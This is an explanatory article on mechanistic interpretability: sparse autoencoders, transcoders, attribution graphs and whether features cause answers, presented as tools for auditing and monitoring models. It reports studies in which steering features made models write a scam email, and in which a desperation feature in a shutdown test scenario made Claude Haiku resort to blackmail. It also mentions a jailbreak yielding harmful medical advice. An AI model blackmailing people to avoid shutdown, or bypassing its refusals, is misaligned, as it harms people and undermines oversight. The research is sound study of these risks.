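# Watching feature activations to understand and oversee AI models

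## What are features, and what does it mean to watch them?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Each piece takes billions of arithmetic operations, and anyone who runs the model can save the intermediate results. For years those results were nearly unreadable, but researchers can now partly break them down into *features*, which are directions in a model's internal activity that tend to be present when a particular concept or function is involved. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, has separate features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code, and fawning praise.

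Watching features means running a model on some text, recording which features are active at each point and how strongly, and looking through the record for clues about how the model produced its answer. Researchers hope these records will help people audit models before release, investigate incidents and monitor models in use. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts.

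### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this running total as the *residual stream*. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can come to include information about the noun "it" refers to. The other part, the feed-forward block or MLP, works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

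An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token in the residual stream. For a 500-token answer, that is about 65 million unlabeled numbers.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

One place to look for meaning in a model is the neuron, a single number inside a feed-forward block. Some neurons have a plain meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. In an early attempt to label neurons in bulk, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons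 of the older GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them.

The best-known explanation for this is the *superposition hypothesis*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A model does better if it can keep track of more concepts than it has neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular, but for vastly more that are *almost* perpendicular. So if each concept has its own direction, spread over many neurons, the model can represent many more concepts than it has neurons. Because these directions overlap a little, one active concept looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low as long as only a few concepts are present at once, which seems true of language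 (most sentences, for example, have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge).

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks that compressed five made-up features into two numbers and then reconstructed them. When all the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were mostly absent, it fit in extra ones by representing them in directions that were not perpendicular. A purely linear network never did this, but adding a ReLU made it possible. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which filters out small amounts of interference. The experiment showed that superposition can happen in networks far simpler than any language model, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the result carries over.

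A neuron can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token, and a model with a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron that mixes two unrelated things, even though there is no superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons can be as sparse a set of units as the features discussed below, and some researchers now question superposition itself.

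### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, an activation should be roughly a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. Older work that represents single words as lists of numbers gives some evidence for something like this. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". The difficulty is finding the directions without being given a list of them.

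The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network trained on a model's activations. It has an encoder, which converts an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder, which uses $f$ to rebuild the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. The $b$ terms, called biases, are learned constants. The *reconstruction error* $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of activations:

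$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily active features are penalized. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards *sparsity*, meaning that most features stay at zero. Without the second term, a network with more features than dimensions could copy its input perfectly and learn nothing. Sparsity also makes it possible to recover a long list of numbers from a short one. This is like solving for more unknowns than there are equations, which works only if we assume that nearly all the unknowns are zero.

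An invented example with small numbers shows the arithmetic. Let activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and let an SAE have three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with biases of −0.1, +0.1 and 0, and the decoder has no bias. The activation (2.1, 1.4) comes in:

- A: 1 × 2.1 + 0 × 1.4 − 0.1 = **2.0**
- B: 0 × 2.1 + 1 × 1.4 + 0.1 = **1.5**
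- C: −0.6 × 2.1 − 0.8 × 1.4 + 0 = −2.38, which the ReLU turns into **0**

The decoder adds 2.0 of A and 1.5 of B to get (2.0, 1.5), leaving an error of (0.1, −0.1). If A stood for bridges and B for San Francisco, the record for this token would be "bridges 2.0, San Francisco 1.5".

The same toy example also shows interference. If C alone is present at strength 1, the activation is (−0.6, −0.8), and the encoder returns exactly 1 for C and zero for the others. But if A and C are both present at strength 1, their directions partly cancel, the activation is (0.4, −0.8), and the encoder returns 0.3 for A and 0.4 for C, both far too low. In two dimensions, no third direction can be nearly perpendicular to both of the first two. With thousands of dimensions, the overlap is usually much milder, but it does not vanish.

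Real SAEs differ from this one mainly in size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Later designs also change how they enforce sparsity, because the penalty in the loss above reduces the strength of every feature, including those that should be active. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features for each token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, compares several such rules. It also notes that the loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so whether the features mean anything to a person has to be tested separately.

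### How features get their labels

The features an SAE learns in training are identified only by number. To find out what feature 26,430 is about, researchers look at the texts that activate it. Since an SAE may have millions of features, they mostly use another language model to do this.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a typical pipeline for describing features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and stored the feature activations. For each feature, they gave a second model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. They then gave a scoring model only the description and some fresh snippets, and asked it to pick out the snippets that activate the feature, which is easy if the description is good. The pipeline cost about $200 per million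 features.

The choice of snippets strongly affects the label. Labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be specific but miss the feature's weaker and more varied uses, while labels based on examples from the whole range of strengths can be so broad that they mean little. Some features can't be labelled this way because their role is to influence the text that comes next. Paulo and colleagues found one that pushes a model towards words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it.

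Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features from many models, has a page for feature 26,430 in one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. One model labelled the feature "Colors in code", and another wrote that it fires on colour specifications in CSS, the language that sets the look of web pages. The second label is narrower, so a reader who saw only the first might expect the feature to be active in places where it is not. *SAEExplainer* (2026) notes that the site's default labels for several widely used SAEs come from GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. The site also has better labels from stronger models. In a newer approach, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe a feature directly from its direction, without example texts. A label from any of these methods is a hypothesis about the feature, and some labels are wrong.

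### The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024 most of this work was on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In May of that year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that did.

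The famous Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on mentions of the bridge in English, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and on photographs of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest natural strength, the model described itself as the bridge. Changing a feature inside the model to see how the output changes is a kind of *intervention* called *steering*.

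Templeton and colleagues also found safety-relevant features for security holes and backdoors in code, sycophantic praise, deception, power-seeking and the development of biological weapons. Steering several of these features changed the model's behaviour. With the scam-email feature turned up, the model wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. When asked to forget a word, which it cannot do, the model said it had. It answered accurately when the researchers turned up a feature for openness and honesty.

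Templeton and colleagues warned against making too much of this. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things, and a feature for deception can be active because the text is a spy novel. They wrote that the study did not show that any of the features were useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. The set of features was also far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Anthropic wrote in its summary for the general public that finding the full set with the techniques of the time would have taken far more computation than training the model had. Since then, researchers have developed more accurate SAEs that need less computation, replacement models that let them trace a computation from feature to feature, and systems that translate activations directly into sentences.

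### What a feature record contains

A record of one answer is in essence a long table. For each token it lists the active features, with their strengths and labels, and if the record is an honest one it also gives the size of the reconstruction error. The study of Claude 3 Sonnet supplies a real fragment. These are the five most active features on the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", strongest first:

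| Feature | What activates it |
|---|---|
| 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 34M/17589304 | The word "bridge" in several languages |
| 34M/26596740 | Words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate" |
| 34M/21213725 | "Bridge" within the names of particular bridges |
| 34M/27724527 | Names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu |

The list makes sense but is rather repetitive. Up to 300 features may be active on this one token, so a 500-token answer could produce 150,000 entries per layer. In the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, researchers complain that even short transcripts yield thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many features are "boring" ones that concern grammar or the exact words in use.

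One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of conversation and train an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the right answer is 88). The ordinary features on that turn were mostly about digits and arithmetic. The strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is surely closer to what an auditor would want to know. But averaging loses detail. When a judging model had to pick out a turn from a set of ten by its features, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

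### Probes

A *probe* is an older and simpler alternative to feature records. It is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. To build one for deception, for example, a researcher collects activations from deceptive and honest texts, then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot x + b$ of an activation $x$ is high for deceptive texts and low for honest ones. A cruder version subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the difference as the direction $w$.

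A probe and an SAE feature each correspond to a direction in activation space, but the directions are found in different ways. A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for and to supply labelled examples. An SAE needs neither, so it can find a feature that nobody thought to look for, but it may have no good feature for the property someone cares about. Templeton and colleagues compared the two in a few cases, building probes by subtraction from the same handful of examples that had led them to a feature. They couldn't interpret the probe directions from the texts that activated them, and steering with those directions mostly failed. This is a weak test of probes, as they acknowledged, because probes are normally trained on many more examples. Once researchers have found a useful feature, they can also use it as a probe on other transcripts, so the distinction is blurry in practice.

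### Active, causal, explanatory

Suppose a record shows that a deception feature was strongly active just before a model gave a false answer. Saying that the record explains the lie combines three separate claims: that the feature was active, that it caused the answer, and that it explains the answer to a person.

The record is direct evidence that a feature was active, but only relative to a particular SAE. A larger SAE often splits a concept into more features. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest SAE had one San Francisco feature and the largest had eleven, so "the San Francisco feature was active" means something different in each.

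To test whether a feature affects a model's answer, researchers can remove it, which is called *ablation*. In the invented example above, removing feature A turns the activation (2.1, 1.4) into (0.1, 1.4), and the model then finishes its computation from there. If the answer changes, A mattered on that prompt. How strongly a feature is active is a poor guide to how much it affects the answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most weakened the correct answer, Sacramento, were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A feature's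 label isn't enough to establish its effect either. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features for "green" that are both active when a model names the colour of grass, though only one affects the answer. Researchers use attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features contributed to which others, to try to map such effects across a whole computation.

An explanation also needs correct labels, and it must include everything that would change the story while staying short enough for someone to follow. It should let that person predict what happens when the question changes. The Bryant example does quite well on prediction. When the question was changed to the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Lakers feature still had a large effect and the California feature hardly any, as expected if the model had answered the original question by going from the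 team to the state and then to its capital. But Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the same method found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence similarly. For the claim that a feature plays a part in the model's own computation, they count the feature's presence alongside a behaviour as weak support and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate support. Stronger support requires controls for reconstruction error and tests of other routes by which the model could have reached the same output. These checks matter because an intervention can change an answer through a route that the model wasn't using before. Such a feature may still be useful for steering the model, even if it gives a false explanation of the model's original answer.

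## How can active features be traced to a particular answer?

When a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the record of its active features might include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and a few hundred others. The list doesn't show whether the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin or simply associated Dallas with Austin. To find out, researchers need to know how the features affected one another. The best-known method is *circuit tracing*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described in *Circuit Tracing*. It produces an attribution graph that explains one output token on one prompt.

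### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE is poorly suited to tracing features to an answer. It breaks down the activation at one point in the model, so it shows what the model represents there but not how the model computed it. Several MLPs lie between a feature in layer 5 and a feature in layer 10. The effect of one input to an MLP depends on all the others, so there is no simple way to say how much a "Texas" feature contributed to a later one.

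A *transcoder* gets around this by imitating the MLP. An SAE learns to rebuild its own input, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and learns to predict that MLP's output, using a small number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are:

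$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that sets every value below a positive threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes active features.

The cross-layer design shortens the graphs. Models often strengthen the same concept in layer after layer, and separate transcoders for each layer show this as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. But the CLT can also hide real steps. On the same prompt, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph doesn't show.

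Training a CLT also takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

### The replacement model

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which otherwise runs like the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for an 18-layer research model and their largest CLT, the two models had the same most likely next token 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model in the studies below, whose CLT had a larger reconstruction error (21.7%, against 11.5% for the research model). The interpretability company Goodfire reports a similar match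 of 59% for the much older GPT-2 Small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

The copy disagrees with the original model half the time, so it can't reliably explain a particular answer unless researchers correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's estimate of it, and add that difference to the copy. Each correction becomes an *error node* in the graph, which can influence features but has no inputs and can't be interpreted.

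Researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which are the numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier token. The patched copy takes these numbers from the original run and treats them as constants. It does the same with the scaling factors that keep the model's activations in a normal range.

On that one prompt, the patched copy gives exactly the same output as the original. The patching guarantees this match, so the match is no evidence that the two reach the output in the same way. Patching also simplifies the arithmetic, because with the MLPs replaced and attention frozen, the total input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph.

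### Adding up the contributions

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, error nodes and candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a connection weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

The weight increases with how closely the direction the source adds to the residual stream lines up with the direction the target responds to, after any frozen attention has carried the signal between tokens.

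Suppose a feature called "say Austin" makes the model more likely to output "Austin", and that it has these inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "say a capital" | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Error node | | | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | | **2.0** |

"Texas" supplies 60% of the total, and 10% comes from an unknown source. The graph predicts that removing "Texas" would lower the total to 0.8. If the threshold of "say Austin" is 1.0, that feature would then switch off completely. Removing "say a capital" instead would leave a total of 1.4, so "say Austin" would stay on.

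These predictions are about the patched copy. In the original model, removing "Texas" might also change the attention patterns, or a later layer might compensate. To test the predictions, researchers have to make the same change in the original and compare the results.

### Pruning and grouping

The same sum applies at every feature, so the "Texas" feature has inputs too, and researchers can follow the edges back to the words of the prompt. But there are far too many edges to follow them all, sometimes millions for a short prompt. Researchers therefore work out which nodes most affect the output, whether directly or through other nodes.

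To do this, researchers ignore the signs of the edges and convert each node's inputs to shares that add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. In the example above, "Texas" has a 0.6 share of "say Austin". If "say Austin" has a 0.5 share of the output "Austin", and "Texas" also has a direct share of 0.2, the total influence of "Texas" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. For a whole graph, with the shares in a matrix $A$, the sum over all paths is

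$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This usually leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. On one prompt it left 55 nodes, while a less strict setting left 236.

The last step is to group the surviving features by hand. When the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active that each respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three into one group, or *supernode*. They tried several ways to automate this, but none covered every grouping they needed. They also left out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about maths. The diagrams in published work therefore depend heavily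 on the researchers' judgement.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Its case studies range from arithmetic to written reasoning that misrepresents how the model got its answer. The simplest is the Dallas prompt, which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin".

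In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and "capital" features feed "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features feed "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to the output "Austin", so Haiku seems to have used two-step reasoning and a memorized shortcut at the same time.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups of features before testing them. They then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values, a stronger change than ablation. The results fit the graph. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

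Lindsey and colleagues also replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, which gave a matching graph with "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding places. They then inhibited the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes took a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

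The swap alone would show only that Haiku *can* get from a state to its capital. Inhibiting "Dallas" adds evidence that it did so on the original prompt. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, though. The technique holds the model's activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer must match the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which don't have this problem.

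Arora and colleagues repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. They also found small groups of neurons that handle particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku wrote the first word of the second line. They had expected Haiku, which writes one token at a time, to write most of the line before selecting a rhyme.

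The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. In the graph for the word "like", they fed into features for comparisons, which helped set up a phrase that could end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Steering these features changed the final word only when done at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. For example, a verse about a bot named Claude included the line "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. Either Haiku doesn't always plan or the CLT lacked features for some of the words, and the graphs can't show which.

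Other models may plan much less. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word (*forward planning*) and to write a context that leads up to it (*backward planning*).

A simple test is to have a model complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where it has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an". Its "accountant" features were active before it wrote the article, and removing them made "an" less likely. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but making their "accountant" features five times as strong greatly improved their results.

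In rhyming couplets, steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line got the larger models to use a new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they did some forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen then took the lines written under steering, cut off the last word, and asked the model to finish them with the new rhyme. It did no better than with its original lines, so it had not built the new lines to suit the new rhyme. In these models, the rhyme information mostly reached the second line near its end, when attention went back to the end of the first line. Haiku's rabbit is good evidence that a language model can plan a line of verse, but it doesn't show that language models generally do so.

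### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those show only a small part of what the model was doing.

Tracing can fail when too many of the nodes are error nodes. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the reason for the refusal couldn't be traced. Tracing can also fail when the cause is an inactive feature, because a standard graph shows only active ones. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. It may make up an answer because one of these features was off when it should have been on.

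The patched copy can also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, which is high enough to make the graphs a useful source of hypotheses. But when they made the same change in the copy and the original, the effects were similar one layer later and differed more with each layer after that.

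Goodfire tried the method on a task that researchers had already worked out in detail, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Using the CLT, Goodfire found relevant features, including several that favour larger numbers, without the laborious experiments of the earlier work. But the overall picture was messier. Some features worked only for a narrow range of starting years, and one influential feature favoured *small* numbers, the opposite of what the task needs.

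Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit using the method could easily miss the computation that matters. They would count an audit that finds nothing wrong as only modest evidence that the model is safe.

### Explaining attention

Frozen attention also causes failures, and it makes the graph nearly useless for some prompts. One example prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" in the prompt. But it leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word rather than another.

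In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled in much of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention layer has many *heads*, each with its own attention pattern. A head gives each earlier token a score, and the scores determine how much the current token draws on each of them. If $x_q$ is the activation at the current token and $x_k$ the activation at an earlier one, the score is

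$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. Since an SAE can rewrite each activation as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over *pairs* of features, one from each token, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so that they know which heads to look at.

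In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads searched both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" from these heads' calculations, Haiku gave generic aunt names instead. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features.

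In a third case, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some of its attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour was right, and others did so when it was wrong. Surprisingly, Haiku didn't appear to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

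To keep track of attention heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, so in this version of the method, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer a simple sum. The method also explains a head's scores better than its final pattern, which depends on how the scores of all the tokens compare. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes hid part of how the "correct answer" features arose.

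### Automation and larger models

A trained person needs an hour or two to understand an attribution graph, so studying thousands of them this way is impractical. In 2026 several teams automated how features are grouped and labelled. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) takes the simplest approach, using GPT-5 mini to describe each feature, sort the descriptions into groups, and then tidy up the groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with almost 600 features.

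The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, all put to the small open model Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely. However, the test was easy because GPT-5 mini saw the prompt, which made "Texas" an obvious group to propose. The pipeline also doesn't use the edges of the graph or the layer and token of each feature, and its labels were too coarse to capture how the model does arithmetic.

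Patel and colleagues then ran it on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another model pick the ten most promising graphs. Two were interesting. In one, the text described a highway beginning to follow "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". River features were active although there was no mention of water in the text, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River". This may be another small case of planning.

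*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes more account of the computation by grouping neurons according to which input tokens drive them and which outputs they promote. Language models then describe each group and score the descriptions by using them to predict the group's behaviour. The score is the correlation between predicted and real behaviour. On the capitals task, automatic descriptions scored about the same as human ones on what drives a group (0.77 against 0.78) and higher on what the group promotes (0.81 against 0.65). The system also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice.

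The other obstacle is the compute needed to train transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen write that work on models above 8 billion parameters is still rare because few open transcoders exist for them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training CLTs and building graphs at larger scale. Using neurons instead avoids the training and leaves no error nodes. In their earlier neuron study, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour almost perfectly on a test of subject-verb agreement. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than CLT features in both reconstruction accuracy and interpretability. The two results are not directly comparable, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the most strongly active neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

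Other researchers have extended the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only what changed between a base model and a reasoning model. Leaving out the computation that the two models share makes its graphs less complete but better for finding out what the extra training did.

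## Does an active feature cause the answer or only accompany it?

Anthropic's May update describes two "green" features that are both active when a model names the colour of grass. When the researchers inhibited them one at a time, only one of the inhibitions changed the answer, from "Green" to "Red". Yet the two features look almost identical, since both are most active on computer code that mentions the colour and both directly promote words for green. Anyone reading only the record of activations would probably credit both with the answer.

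The other feature seems to be about green as a hex code, the notation web pages use for colours. When the researchers inhibited this feature and asked for the hex value of green, the model answered 0000FF (blue) instead of 00FF00. So the same feature helps cause the answer to one question but only accompanies the answer to another.

### What labels leave out

The two green features connect to different later features. The hex feature feeds features that predict the next digits of a colour code. The other feeds features for naming colours in several languages, including a feature that makes the model say "green". Anthropic's researchers ranked these connections by their weights, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together.

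One experiment tested whether the connections help predict a feature's effect. It used 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike, but only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and a random order would score 0.5 on average.

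| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did better when it was given the connections, but it was often wrong even with all the information. With only the activating texts, which most feature labels are based on, it did little better than guessing. The researchers had picked features that were hard to tell apart, so labels are probably more informative than this in general. The test was also very small, with only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

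The researchers also tested the idea on misbehaviour. In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns that someone is about to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several similar-looking features for desperation, one connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Only the first made Haiku resort to blackmail when turned up. This is good evidence that the feature can produce blackmail, but it doesn't show that the feature is responsible when a model blackmails someone without any steering. Researchers could test that by removing the feature in such a case.

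A label can also correctly describe when a feature is active and still be a poor guide to what the feature does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes both the text that activates a feature and the tokens that the feature promotes. They compared the two descriptions for 215 features of Gemma 2 2B whose descriptions had passed their tests, and found that 70.7% of the pairs differed in meaning. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another is active on the word "progress" and promotes British English words such as "whilst", for no apparent reason. However, the standard for counting two descriptions as the same was strict, so even a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes words such as "statutes" counted as a difference.

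### Two models with the same record

Better labels and more data would help, but some questions about cause can't be answered from recorded activations alone. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved a general result of this kind.

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same strength in the data. Model P computes its output from $x_1$, and model Q computes it from $x_2$:

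| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Observed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $x_2$ removed | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

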